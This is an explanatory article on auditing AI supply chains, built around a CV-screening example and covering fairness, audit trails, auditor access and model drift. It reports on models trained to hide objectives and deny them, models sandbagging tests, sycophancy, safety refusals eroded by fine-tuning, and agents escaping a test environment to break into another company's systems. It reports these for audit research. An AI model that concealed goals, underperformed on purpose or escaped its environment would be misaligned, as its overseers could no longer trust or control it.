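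Their second experiment was about fairness. They trained over 10,000 image classifiers to distinguish water birds from land birds, and treated the background (water or land) as a stand-in for a sensitive attribute such as sex. They first trained base models with penalties of varying strength for treating the two backgrounds unequally, then fine-tuned each model's final layer on new images, again with varying penalties.

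Fine-tuning could undo the fairness of the base model, but the base model still limited what the downstream developer could achieve. The stronger the upstream penalty, the more accuracy the developer had to give up for a given level of fairness, and the choice of fairness measure upstream mattered more than the choice downstream. An integrator therefore cannot assume that its screener is fair just because an auditor found the underlying model fair. If the screener is unfair, the integrator may have fewer ways to fix it than its own auditor supposes. However, these results come from bird photographs and may not apply to CVs, and fine-tuning more than the final layer might give a developer more freedom.

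Language models can lose safeguards in a similar way. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that fine-tuning two open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, on 100 harmless examples of ordinary instructions substantially disrupted their refusals of harmful requests. Choosing the 100 examples that conflicted least with the earlier safety training reduced the damage but did not prevent it. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) adds that software for detecting toxic content cannot catch such examples, because they contain nothing toxic.

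The integrator in the CV example has 200,000 old CVs for fine-tuning, so its auditor would need to repeat the provider's safety tests afterwards. Many companies probably skip this step. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) reports about 2,700 models derived from four small base models on the sharing site Hugging Face, and warns that organisations may reuse such models without repeating the original safety training. These studies concern refusals, so they do not show whether fine-tuning would change how a model ranks women.

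### Testing a connection

To test a connection, an auditor has to vary the parts on both sides of it. Suppose the women's impact ratio falls in the same month that the provider releases a new version of its model and the integrator rewrites its instructions. The auditor runs the same set of CVs through all four combinations and gets these ratios:

| | Old instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|
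| **Old model version** | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| **New model version** | 0.90 | 0.74 |

Neither change does much harm without the other. The provider's auditor would have found no problem when testing the new model with the old instructions, and neither would an integrator testing its new instructions on the old model. To test all four combinations, someone needs both versions of the model and both versions of the instructions, and the provider may already have withdrawn the old model.

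Three parts with two versions each can be combined in eight ways, and ten such parts in 1,024. An auditor cannot test every connection this thoroughly, so she has to choose the ones where a failure would do the most harm or where something has recently changed.

### When a finding carries over

Some audit findings stay true whatever happens later in the chain. If an audit establishes that a labelling contractor paid its workers $1.50 an hour, or that a dataset's licence forbids commercial use, later fine-tuning does not change that. Findings about a model's behaviour are more likely to become outdated, but they can still help if the auditor knows the conditions under which they hold.

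For selection rates, the results from each stage can be multiplied if each auditor measured the people who actually reached that stage. A ratio that the interview vendor calculated on its own test data cannot be used this way, because the screener may have changed the mix of candidates. For error rates among qualified applicants, the stages must also share a definition of "qualified", as Bower and colleagues found.

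Several employers' decisions can also combine fairly, but only under demanding conditions. Suppose two people with slightly different qualifications have a 10% and a 15% chance of an offer from each employer, and this five-point difference is acceptable. If each applies to five employers that decide independently, their chances of at least one offer are 41% and 56%, a difference of 15 points. Dwork and Ilvento proved that the gap stays within its original limit if everyone already has at least a 50% chance of success and the next employer also gives them at least a 50% chance, but few job applicants have chances that high.

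Dwork and colleagues offer a more practical solution. The designer of an early stage can make it robust to a whole family of later stages if someone describes that family in advance. A model provider or an integrator would therefore state which uses and settings its tests cover. For example, the integrator might test the CV screener for cut-offs that select between 10% and 50% of applicants. An employer that stays within that range can rely on the finding, but one that selects the top 3% needs a new test. This approach also avoids settling the whole process when the first stage is built, which Dwork and colleagues consider impractical because employers often change their policies.

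### Three proposed methods

*capAI* (Floridi, Holweg and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a company review its AI system at five stages: design, development, evaluation, operation and retirement. The company records its answers in an internal review protocol, which stays confidential unless a contract or legal dispute requires disclosure. From the protocol, the company produces an external scorecard covering the system's purpose, values, data and governance. A third document, the summary datasheet, goes into the EU's public database of high-risk systems.

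The integrator could give its scorecard to the employer, whose auditor would then know what to check. Including retirement also makes sense, because a provider that withdraws a model affects every product built on it. But the method is organized around the stages of one system's life rather than the companies in a chain, and the company does most of the internal review itself. The method also dates from March 2022 and is based on a draft of the AI Act, so it is a poor guide to current legal requirements.

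*Pragmatic auditing* (Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues, 2024) focuses on what the auditor does. She first maps the system onto four steps: defining the problem, managing the data, managing the model, and deployment. Each step should have an owner, documents and a clear decision on whether to continue. A risk assessment of each step determines the audit's scope. During fieldwork, she collects what the developers disclose and runs experiments wherever she has access.

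Some of the auditor's tests check whether the system matches its specification. Others look for problems the specification missed, although tests invented for one system make audits harder to compare. In her report, she also sets when the next audit should happen, which could be on a certain date or after an event such as the system's use in a new social setting. Benbouzid and colleagues piloted the procedure on real systems at two organisations. The procedure would suit an auditor hired by the integrator, but it does not require the integrator's suppliers to answer her questions.

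Mökander and colleagues' *Auditing large language models* (2023) comes closest to an audit of the whole chain. It proposes three linked audits by independent outsiders: a governance audit of the model provider, a model audit before anyone adapts the model, and continuous audits of the applications built on it. The governance audit creates an audit trail, a time-ordered record of the model's development. The model audit examines at least performance, robustness, information security and truthfulness. Mökander and colleagues argue that these audits give effective assurance only when coordinated. For example, an application auditor can monitor results over time but depends on the governance auditor to confirm that the provider has a plan for acting on them.

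They considered adding governance audits of downstream developers but decided there were too many developers. In the CV example, this leaves out the integrator's procedures, such as who may rewrite the screener's instructions. The table therefore adds the integrator, as well as the data supplier, to show what each auditor could pass on.

| Audit | Output | Use in later audits |
|---|---|---|
| Data | List of sources, results of samples, groups with few examples, removal log | Tells the model's auditor which faults and groups to test |
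| Provider's governance | Release records, permitted uses, names of those responsible | Identifies the version to test and dates any change |
| Model | Test results and known weaknesses for each version | Tells the integrator's auditor which tests to repeat after fine-tuning |
| Integrated product | Results for the parser, instructions and ranking; range of tested settings | Lets the employer's auditor check whether the settings fall within that range |
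| Deployment | Selection and error rates, complaints, decisions that recruiters overturned | Goes back to the integrator and provider, who add new tests |

The last row matters most for repairs, because the employer is the first to see many faults and usually the least able to correct them. It is also the easiest to neglect, because a provider has thousands of customers and none of these three methods guarantees that an employer's finding reaches someone who will act on it.

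### How far practice has got

Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, looked for audits that examine how the parts of an AI system work together. They searched six databases, added papers from their own collection, and screened 4,259 documents. They kept 58. Their review, published in August 2026, sorts the connections that these audits examine into three kinds, which would look like this in the CV example:

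- Between components of one system, such as whether the parser passes dates to the ranking in a format it can read.
- Between a system and its surroundings, such as how recruiters use the scores.
- Between two or more AI systems, such as when one company's language model summarises each CV and another company's model scores the summary.

The 58 documents assess 33 qualities, only three of which are specific to integration. Six documents (10.3%) assess compatibility, meaning whether connected parts work properly together. Five (8.6%) assess completeness, or whether a process contains everything it needs, and four (6.9%) assess oversight, or whether someone has clear authority to make and overrule decisions. By contrast, 69.0% assess technical performance, and some of these measure only the model but treat the result as a finding about the whole system.

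Almost two-thirds of the documents (65.5%) propose or describe an approach instead of applying an existing one. Fewer than 5% refer to an established standard or certification, and over half do not specify who the auditor is. Hiring accounts for 12.1% of the documents, second only to healthcare. Even the audit that the hiring company Pymetrics commissioned covered a single product and did not examine how that product worked with other tools, because the auditors lacked access to them.

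Audits rarely crossed the boundary between companies. Davis and colleagues found that most work on connected AI systems assessed the upstream model and the downstream use separately, and that providers and integrators seldom worked together to trace a fault from one to the other. In an audit of AI development at the drug company AstraZeneca, the auditors were limited in what they could examine because the company depended on outside partners for data and models.

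The searches ended in November 2024, so the review misses two years of fast-moving work. It also relies mainly on academic databases, which would not include companies' confidential audits. The figures are therefore a better guide to what researchers had published by then than to what auditors do now. Even so, the case for whole-chain audits rests much more on theory and experiments than on a record of such audits finding faults that other audits missed.

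### Cost, duplication and coordination

Cen and colleagues found about 9,700 organisations in the AI supply chain before filtering out those that appeared only once or twice, and private deals do not appear in public documents. Nobody could audit all the ties between these organisations. A single product involves fewer ties, but auditing them all can still cost more than an employer can afford.

Much of the expense comes from repeating the same audits. Suppose one data supplier serves one model provider, whose model 200 integrators use, and each integrator has 50 employers as customers. If each of the 10,000 employers commissioned its own audits of all four stages, there would be 40,000 audits. If auditors shared their findings, there would be 10,202: one of the supplier, one of the provider, 200 of the integrators and 10,000 of the employers. Most of the 10,202 would be fairly small checks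 of local results. However, a mistake in a shared audit would affect everyone who relied on it.

Mökander and colleagues call the choice between auditing providers and auditing applications a false one, because some risks can be addressed only in the application, while others are best managed by the provider. Auditing only the employers is therefore not enough, even though it would be cheaper still and any serious fault might be expected to show up in their results.

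Coordination is harder to arrange than sharing because the provider, the integrator and the employer each control part of the chain, and none can order the others to take part in an audit. Davis and colleagues note that it is unclear when an integrator has modified a model enough to take on further duties under the EU's AI Act. They also describe how Belo, a financial technology company in Argentina that depended on Anthropic's Claude, lost access to it without warning. The loss disrupted more than 60 accounts, and Belo's only recourse was an online form. A test of Claude's abilities would not have revealed this dependence, but an auditor of Belo could have asked what the company would do if the model became unavailable.

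Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) offer a partial answer in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*. Their method starts with a table listing what leaders, developers, users, affected communities and others are responsible for at each stage. The assessor then interviews them to find out whether they met those responsibilities, compares the system with a list of good practices, and recommends improvements. The researchers tried the method on a large private company's tool for tagging business documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing, and interviewed six experts. They report early evidence that the method is usable and finds problems specific to each system.

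Such a table would at least show when nobody has accepted a task, such as checking the parser after every update. It cannot make an unwilling supplier cooperate, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs larger and longer studies. In the CV example, the integrator is probably the best company to coordinate the work, because it has contracts with both the provider and the employer and builds most of the connections that need testing. However, it should not judge whether those connections work, because it builds most of them itself.

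### Supplier audits and system tests in other industries

Makers of aircraft and medical devices also buy parts from many companies, and they have long checked both the individual parts and how they work together. Under the quality standard ISO 13485, supplier audits help medical-device manufacturers establish that the parts they buy are satisfactory. In aerospace, audits of how components work together date back to the 1960s and are now mandatory for all aircraft. Davis and colleagues identify three conditions behind these audits: the auditor is independent, follows a recognised standard, and tests for a fault at the level where it would occur. To find a fault that arises between two parts, the auditor therefore has to test them while they are connected.

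An engineering case study that they cite lists four common integration faults, and each has a plausible equivalent in hiring:

- Steps happen in the wrong order. The product applies the cut-off before it corrects a known error in the scores.
- A change removes a safety margin. The employer stops having recruiters reread rejected CVs because the new model is more accurate on average.
- A warning does not reach anyone. The parser fails to read a CV and passes on an empty field, which the ranking treats as a lack of experience.
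- An unexpected input produces an unexpected result. A CV in two columns comes out with the applicant's jobs and dates mixed up.

A supplier audit of the parser might find that it sometimes returns empty fields, but only a test of the connected product would show that those fields lead to rejections. The objection about duplicated work therefore overstates how much the two checks overlap. The system's tester can also use the supplier audit's findings to choose which failures to provoke.

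The Medical Device Single Audit Program offers one way to reduce the remaining duplication. It lets regulators in different countries rely on the same audit, with full access to what the auditor examined. A similar arrangement for AI would let one audit of a model provider serve many integrators and several regulators. Davis and colleagues argue that intellectual property has not prevented auditors from getting access in other industries and should not in AI.

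The approach does not always work, even in these industries. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, although aviation already had the right kinds of mandatory audit. According to the analyses that Davis and colleagues cite, Boeing changed the aircraft's control software without adequately reviewing how it fitted with the rest of the system, and pilots lacked training in how to respond when it went wrong.

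A small vendor of CV software is in a weaker position than an aircraft manufacturer to get evidence from its suppliers. The manufacturer has to get the whole aircraft certified before anyone can fly it, so it has a strong reason to obtain that evidence. The vendor cannot point to such a requirement when it asks a large model provider for evidence, and the provider may replace its model several times a year. The vendor could still run a fixed set of test CVs through the complete product whenever any part changes, which would cost far less than a test flight.

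## Which documents and access auditors need

When the integrator runs test CVs through its finished product, it sees the scores but not how the model arrived at them. The four views differ first on whether an auditor can manage with scores and documents or has to see inside the model. An employer's auditor can do much of her work with selection rates and applicant records. A model provider's auditor has to judge how the model might behave in situations nobody has tested, so she is more likely to need access to its internals and to the people who trained it.

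*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that an auditor almost always needs to choose inputs to the system and see the outputs. It argues that the audit's purpose must justify any further access, because access can expose trade secrets and private data. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that such queries alone miss too much. Both papers consider documents alone insufficient, so they differ mainly on how often an auditor needs more than queries.

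Many outside auditors have less than this minimum. Ojewale, Steed and colleagues interviewed 35 audit practitioners and catalogued 390 tools for *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024). They found plenty of tools for measuring a system's performance, but auditors struggled to get good data that the audited company had not compromised.

### What the documents at each stage can prove

| Stage | Main documents | Who holds them | What they can prove | What they cannot prove |
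|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data and labelling | Datasheets, licences, labelling instructions, removal logs | Data supplier and its contractors | Where the supplier says the data came from, and on what terms | How a model trained on the data behaves |
| Computing | Job logs, electricity and water readings | Cloud company or data centre | Which jobs ran, when, and how much energy they used | What the model learned |
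| Model training | Model card, technical documentation, release records | Model provider | Which version the provider tested and who approved it | How the model ranks CVs under the integrator's instructions |
| Adaptation and integration | Technical documentation, old versions of the instructions, test reports, supplier agreements | Integrator | How the parts fit together and how the product did in tests | What happens with the employer's cut-off and applicants |
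| Deployment and monitoring | Operating logs, applicant records, overrides, complaints | Employer, partly the integrator | What happened to each applicant | Why the model gave a particular score |

Some of these documents describe what should happen, and others record what did. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe et al., 2025) distinguishes records about a system, such as risk assessments and training manuals, from those the system generates as it runs. For a CV screener, a written rule that recruiters must reread every rejected CV is a record about the system. Only the system's log of which rejected CVs they opened can show whether they followed the rule.

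An auditor can still learn something useful from documents alone. Gomez and colleagues cite METR's review of how OpenAI tested whether someone could fine-tune its open model gpt-oss-120b to a dangerous level of ability. METR examined a written description of the method and recommended changes, but it had no access to the weights and ran no tests of its own. It could therefore judge whether the tests were well designed, but not whether the model was safe.

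### Model cards and the AI Act's documents

A model card is a short document, usually public, that describes a model's intended uses, test results and known weaknesses. An integrator can use it to choose a model, but an auditor needs more than it contains. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) point out in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* that such documents are snapshots, often compiled by hand for a particular release. The card for the model inside the CV screener, for example, would not show which version scored an application in April.

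The EU's AI Act requires much more detail for high-risk systems, including recruitment software. These duties start later than those for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. In the Act's terms, the integrator is the "provider" of the CV screener. It has to write technical documentation before it sells the product, keep it up to date, and retain it for ten years. Annex IV lists the contents, which include:

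- the product's purpose, version and design, and the reasons for the main design choices;
- any pre-trained models or outside tools, and how the integrator used or modified them;
- where the data came from, and how people selected, labelled and cleaned them;
- the measures for human oversight;
- the tests, including those for discriminatory effects, with dated and signed reports.

The signed reports are particularly useful because an auditor can ask the people who signed them what they tested and then repeat some of the tests. However, a small vendor may use a simplified form. If the integrator sells recruitment software, it assesses its own compliance, so perhaps nobody outside the company will read the documentation unless an authority asks for it.

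The model provider has to prepare two sets of information, one for authorities that ask for it and one for integrators.

| Information about a general-purpose model | Authorities (Annex XI) | Integrators (Annex XII) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks, acceptable uses, release date, licence, architecture and size | Yes | Yes |
| How to connect the model to other software | Yes | Yes |
| Type and origin of the training data, and how the provider curated them | Yes, in more detail | Yes, where applicable |
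| Training methods and main design choices | Yes | No |
| Computing power and energy used | Yes | No |
| Evaluation results and adversarial tests, for models with systemic risk | Yes | No |

Integrators must also receive enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. The Code of Practice combines both sets of information in a single Model Documentation Form, which shows whether each entry is for the EU's AI Office, national authorities or integrators. The public summary of training content is a separate document.

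The employer's auditor is not entitled to either set. The employer gets the integrator's instructions for use, which must cover the product's accuracy, its known risks and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups. To learn more about the model, the auditor depends on what the integrator knows and may pass on.

Article 25 of the Act requires the integrator and its component suppliers to agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the integrator needs to comply. For the CV screener, a useful agreement would specify how much notice the model provider gives before changing the model, how long it keeps requests, and whether an auditor may test an old version. The Act leaves such terms to the companies and protects their trade secrets. A small vendor therefore has a legal reason to ask a large provider for help, but little say over how much it gets. If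 the parser is free open-source software, its developers do not have to sign such an agreement.

Even a complete set of documents may be poor evidence. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) reports that developers often regard documenting their data as time-consuming and optional, especially when they work on several projects at once. Auditors should therefore check when each document was written. A data description written the week before the audit may be accurate, but it is not evidence that anyone checked the data before training.

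### How an audit trail works

Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. The Act specifies minimum log entries for certain biometric systems but not for recruitment software. The integrator and the employer must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If they delete logs after six months, an auditor who arrives in October to examine January to June will have no logs for January to March.

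Ojewale and colleagues propose a fuller audit trail for language models, a time-ordered record in which any later change is detectable. Software would record technical events, such as dataset registration, the start and end of fine-tuning, test results, new instructions, changes in settings and incidents. People would record decisions, including approvals, exceptions to the usual rules and formal statements about licences or testing. For each decision, they would record the person responsible, the reason and any conditions. An auditor could then compare a change with its approval without searching through old emails.

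Three entries from the CV screener's trail might look like this, with invented and much shortened fingerprints:

| Entry | Event | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 March: integrator approves version 7 of the instructions | start | a41c |
| 2 | 10 March: employer raises the cut-off from 55 to 60 | a41c | 7be0 |
| 3 | 12 March: screener gives application 5127 a score of 58 | 7be0 | 03d9 |

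The fingerprint, or hash, is a number that a program calculates from the text of an entry. Any change to the text almost certainly produces a different number. The fingerprint of entry *i* is *hᵢ* = *H*(*eᵢ*, *hᵢ*₋₁), where *eᵢ* is the entry's content and *H* is the function that calculates the fingerprint, so each fingerprint also depends on the one before. Suppose the employer later edits entry 2 to make it look as if the cut-off was always 60. The entry's fingerprint changes to, say, c2f8, but entry 3 still contains the original, 7be0. An auditor who recalculates the chain from the start will find the mismatch.

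The chain alone does not stop someone who controls the whole file from tampering with it. That person can change entry 2 and recalculate every later fingerprint, or delete the latest entries and leave a shorter chain that still passes the check. To prevent this, the companies can sign their entries and regularly deposit the latest fingerprint with an outsider. Ojewale and colleagues mention signatures and outside timestamping services as ways to strengthen their design.

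Companies can also link their audit trails without opening them to each other. The model provider could give the integrator a signed reference to an entry in its trail, with the model's version number and a fingerprint of the relevant file. The integrator's auditor can then confirm that the entry exists and has not changed, without reading the confidential parts. Ojewale and colleagues used a small open-source program to show that the basic recording and checking are feasible, but they did not test whether companies would share such references or whether audits would improve.

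A log cannot show an event that nobody recorded, and the chain protects false entries as well as true ones. A log also does not show whether one event caused another, only the order in which they happened. If the women's impact ratio fell a day after a change in the instructions, the change may be responsible, but the auditor needs a test to find out. An approval in the log does not show that the person who gave it had read the test results.

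Record-keeping can also change the behaviour it is meant to record. Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 practitioners and found evidence that employees resist some record-keeping practices. If recruiters know that the software logs how long they spend on each rejected CV, some may leave files open while they do something else. The logs also contain personal data about applicants and staff, so keeping them all indefinitely would create a privacy risk.

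### Where the records stop for one applicant

From the employer's records, an auditor can tell why application 5127 was rejected, but not why it scored 58. The cut-off had risen to 60 two days earlier, and no recruiter opened the file. The applicant would have passed under the old cut-off.

To explain an applicant's score, the auditor needs the integrator's copy of the CV, the fields that the parser extracted, the instructions in force when the CV was scored, the model's answer, and the formula that turned the answer into a score. She might find that the parser attached the dates of one job to another, so that the CV seemed to contain a three-year gap. She corrects the dates and runs the CV 20 times, because the model's answers vary, and it scores between 64 and 67. The parser's mistake is very probably why the applicant didn't get an interview.

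If the parser made no mistake, the auditor has to go to the model provider next. The provider may know which version of the model answered the request and whether one of the provider's own filters or standing instructions, which the integrator cannot see, affected the answer. Even the version number may not identify exactly which model ran, because Brundage and colleagues report that providers sometimes switch to a weaker or compressed version when their servers are overloaded, without telling testers. The provider may also have deleted the request by the time anyone asks for it.

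The auditor has then reached the accountability horizon, the point beyond which a company cannot see. A company usually knows its own suppliers and customers, and perhaps theirs, but little about anyone further away. The horizon differs for each company. The employer may not know which company trained the model, and the recruitment agency that supplied the old CVs may not know that the screener exists. An auditor working for the employer starts with what the employer knows and can learn more only if contracts or laws give her access.

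Ordinary training does not record which documents led to the score of 58, so the auditor would not find this information even if she had every document the provider used. A better contract can therefore move the accountability horizon, but it cannot provide the missing record. If the integrator gave her the files and computing time, she could fine-tune the model again without the agency's CVs and compare the scores. Doing the same for the original training would cost far too much.

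### Kinds of access, from queries to staff

Casper and colleagues sort access into "black-box", "grey-box", "white-box" and "outside-the-box". The table lists access to staff separately from "outside-the-box" access because interviews and documents provide different evidence.

| Access | What the auditor can use | What it could add for the CV screener |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only (black-box) | Inputs of her choice and the resulting outputs | Selection rates and paired applications |
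| Partial internals (grey-box) | Some internal signals, such as the probabilities of different answers | A slight preference for men that does not yet change the final answer |
| Full internals (white-box) | Weights, activations (the numbers inside the model as it works) and the ability to fine-tune it | Whether the model represents an applicant's sex, and which inputs make it fail |
| Training data and development records (outside-the-box) | Data, code, design decisions and the company's own test results | Whether the old CVs contain the same bias, and whether anyone noticed |
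| Staff | Interviews and demonstrations | Whether people follow the written procedures, and which documents are missing |

The table's rows run roughly from the least to the most access an auditor can request, but a lower row does not replace the ones above it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* explains that the same training data can produce models that differ in accuracy and fairness, so an auditor with all the data but no model could not tell how the screener treats women. The training procedure is arguably a company's most valuable secret, yet it can reveal a problem that is hard to see from outside. Around 2017, Facebook's news feed began to give emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like". The company's researchers later found that posts with angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An earlier audit of the procedure might at least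 have made the company justify the choice.

Querying a model can reveal a fault but can rarely rule one out. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may flatter its users' political views. An auditor could hold many conversations without finding flattery, but it might still appear in the next one. If no program could tell from the model's activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, the auditor would have stronger evidence that the model did not adjust its answers to users' politics. An auditor could use the same method to look for an applicant's sex in the CV screener's activations. Finding it there would prove less, since a model may represent someone's sex without using it in the score.

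Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, add time and information to the comparison. An auditor with full internals and three days may find less than one with ordinary queries and a month. Outside evaluators had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining it, so Charnock and colleagues propose three levels:

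- AL1: queries and minimal information, for minor updates or models that pose little systemic risk.
- AL2: partial internals and substantial information, for models with significantly greater abilities.
- AL3: full internals and comprehensive information, for the largest advances or when the decision to release depends on the result.

These levels describe what an auditor receives. The AI Assurance Levels described earlier also depend on how far she has to trust the company.

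### What more access achieved in experiments

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues tested the value of access by training a language model to pursue an objective and conceal it, then asking four teams to find out what was wrong. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four succeeded. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) attributes their success to having access to the model's weights and training data, and reports that the team that could only send queries failed.

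Supporters of deeper access often cite this result, but four teams and one model are not much evidence. If access made no difference and exactly one team failed, there would be a one-in-four chance that it was the team with only queries. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of having the weights from the effect of having the data. Another 2025 study, by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, also suggests that deeper access helps, since auditors with only queries could not reliably identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

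Sheshadri and colleagues ran a much larger comparison. They built 56 models from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B by combining 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation, with two ways of teaching the behaviour and two ways of training the model to deny it. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. After each investigation it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any was right.

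| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many generated texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus making the model write a user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus writing the start of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus adjusting the internals to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools used a helper model to generate many varied prompts and did not use the audited model's internals. Without the helper, the same techniques were no better than ordinary chat. The honesty adjustment made audits worse because it produced false admissions of faults, and the auditor wasted time on them. Other internal tools sometimes helped. On one model, ordinary chat revealed the model's opposition to AI regulation in one of 16 attempts, while a tool that describes activations in words raised this to 14. But on the models hardest to audit,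 no tool improved the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

These results do not contradict the 2025 experiment, because none of the tools gave the auditor the training data. A fairly small AI model may also use internal evidence less well than a team of specialists. In some cases a tool correctly pointed to the hidden behaviour, but the auditor failed to draw the right conclusion. The best tools also required the auditor to control the raw text that the model received, which a customer's chat window does not allow. "Queries only" can therefore mean different things, so a contract should specify which kinds of query the auditor may make.

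In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues asked whether more data or computing power could make up for less access. They trained small networks to act as auditors on three tasks, varying their data, computing power and access.

The first task was to estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. Access to the classifier's internals reduced the error by only 1 to 3 percentage points. Increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced it by 4 to 10 points, provided the auditing network was large enough. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the outputs. An auditor measuring the CV screener's impact ratio should probably ask for more CVs before asking for the weights.

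In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. The researchers measured success as the chance that the auditor rated a randomly chosen manipulated answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. With only the final predictions, the auditor stayed at about 0.5 however many queries it made. Full access raised the average to about 0.69.

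The third task was to detect lies by four large language models. Access to one layer of internals helped a lot, and further layers added very little. With 100 example conversations and one layer, the auditor scored 0.92, compared with 0.90 with 3,000 conversations and no internals. With 3,000 conversations and one layer, it scored 0.98. But auditors with full access and the most data averaged only 0.67 on kinds of lies they had not seen in training, and more access sometimes made them worse.

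The first two tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs, and the auditors learned from examples with known answers, which real auditors seldom have. The exact numbers will not carry over to a CV screener, but the general pattern is more useful. Output tests work well when the question is about outputs and the company is honest, while an auditor who suspects manipulation needs access to the model's internals. This explains part of the disagreement between the views, since measuring selection rates and searching for a concealed objective are very different audits.

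### Trade secrets, security and the replies

Companies have good reasons to be careful about giving auditors access. Charnock and colleagues describe how someone could use the probabilities of a model's answers to work out its size and architecture. An auditor who learns how a safety filter works could help people evade it, deliberately or through a leak. Auditors also work for competing companies and may take ideas from one to another. Goyal and colleagues note that outsiders can use even queries to extract training data or train a rival model. The risk assessment rules in California's privacy law do not require a business to divulge trade secrets.

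Some companies have argued that auditors do not need any access to a system's internals. Casper and colleagues quote Google telling EU lawmakers in 2021 that there would always be better ways to check a system's performance, such as testing inputs and outputs, than direct access to its source code. The experiments support this for some questions about performance, but not for manipulation.

To protect a company's secrets, auditors could work at its offices, on computers from which they cannot copy anything. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs over 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities, which hold secrets at least as dangerous as a model's weights. But working on site does not guarantee much access. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices in the only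 outside investigation. Goyal and colleagues report that they were limited to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report.

Auditors can do some of this work remotely if the company runs their tools on its own servers and sends back the results, so the weights never leave the company. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access. Some results would still let an auditor reconstruct the weights, so the company has to be able to refuse certain requests. Casper and colleagues want a process for settling disputes over these refusals, since the company could otherwise reject any test it disliked. A company can also share less than the model's internals. According to Gomez and colleagues, OpenAI gave the evaluation organisation Apollo Research temporary, restricted access to the written reasoning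 of its o3 and o4-mini models.

Confidentiality terms are the simplest protection against leaks. The company can give the auditor an account that expires, limit her to the files she needs, log what she opens, and make her liable for any leaks she causes. Financial auditors have long worked under similar rules. Casper and colleagues suggest that a company's own researchers may be a greater risk, because competitors regularly try to hire them. The contract should also list the findings the auditor may publish. Otherwise, the company could use a clause meant to protect the weights to hide a bad result.

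Cryptography and special hardware could reduce how much the auditor and the model provider have to trust each other. The provider could publish a fingerprint of its model, then use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a particular score came from that model without revealing the weights. The CV screener's auditor would then know that the provider had not replaced the model since she tested it. A secure enclave, a protected part of a computer chip, could run her private test CVs through the provider's private model and show each side only the agreed results.

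Neither method is ready for routine audits of the largest models. Charnock and colleagues expect that such tools will have to handle large computations more efficiently and become easier to operate. Secure enclaves, for example, still require everyone involved to be online at the same time. The methods can also prove only narrow claims. A proof that the approved model gave application 5127 a score of 58 would not reveal that the parser had mixed up the applicant's dates.

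## How long an audit finding stays true

An auditor can describe the CV screener only as it was when she tested it, however much access she has. Suppose she finishes in June and reports that the impact ratio for women is 0.86. In August the model provider adds a safety filter, and the ratio falls to 0.77. The employer has changed nothing, and the audit on its website still lists the ratio as 0.86.

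### Version drift and product drift

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) describes two ways a rented model can change. In version drift, the model behind a name stays the same but the provider serves it differently, for example with new hardware, safety filters or default settings. In product drift, the provider replaces the model behind the name or withdraws it.

Providers have documented both. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that three infrastructure bugs intermittently made Claude's answers worse between August and early September 2025. Users complained from early August, but their complaints looked much like normal variation in feedback, and Anthropic opened an investigation only late that month. Product drift can be just as easy to miss. Google announced on 8 October 2026 that requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash now go automatically to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A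 CV screener built on the older model would have kept working while running on the newer one.

Outsiders often cannot tell what has changed. In April 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o became unusually agreeable after a training update, and OpenAI reversed the update within four days (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026, *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*). The model was called GPT-4o throughout, so researchers who had tested it days earlier could not know whether their results still applied.

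### The same audit a year later

Facchini measured the effect of such changes by repeating one audit. Each language model played a venture capitalist, read a short pitch for a start-up, and answered whether it would invest and how much, in euros. Only the founder's name, pronouns and university varied. The names suggested a man or a woman from one of six groups: White American, French, Han Chinese, Latinx, Kurdish or Roma. The universities were three elite ones (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua) and a less prestigious one from each of the same countries (Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology). This gave 216 founders, and each model judged each founder 25 times.

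Facchini ran the audit on four models in September 2025, on six in September 2026, and on six again that October, this time with six different pitches. The three rounds took 248,400 calls to the models.

A year later, Facchini could repeat the audit in the same way for only one of the four original models. Google and Mistral had shut theirs down, and Together AI, which hosted the DeepSeek model, had withdrawn it from the service Facchini used. The remaining model was a dated version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, still available under the same name. The prompts were identical, character for character.

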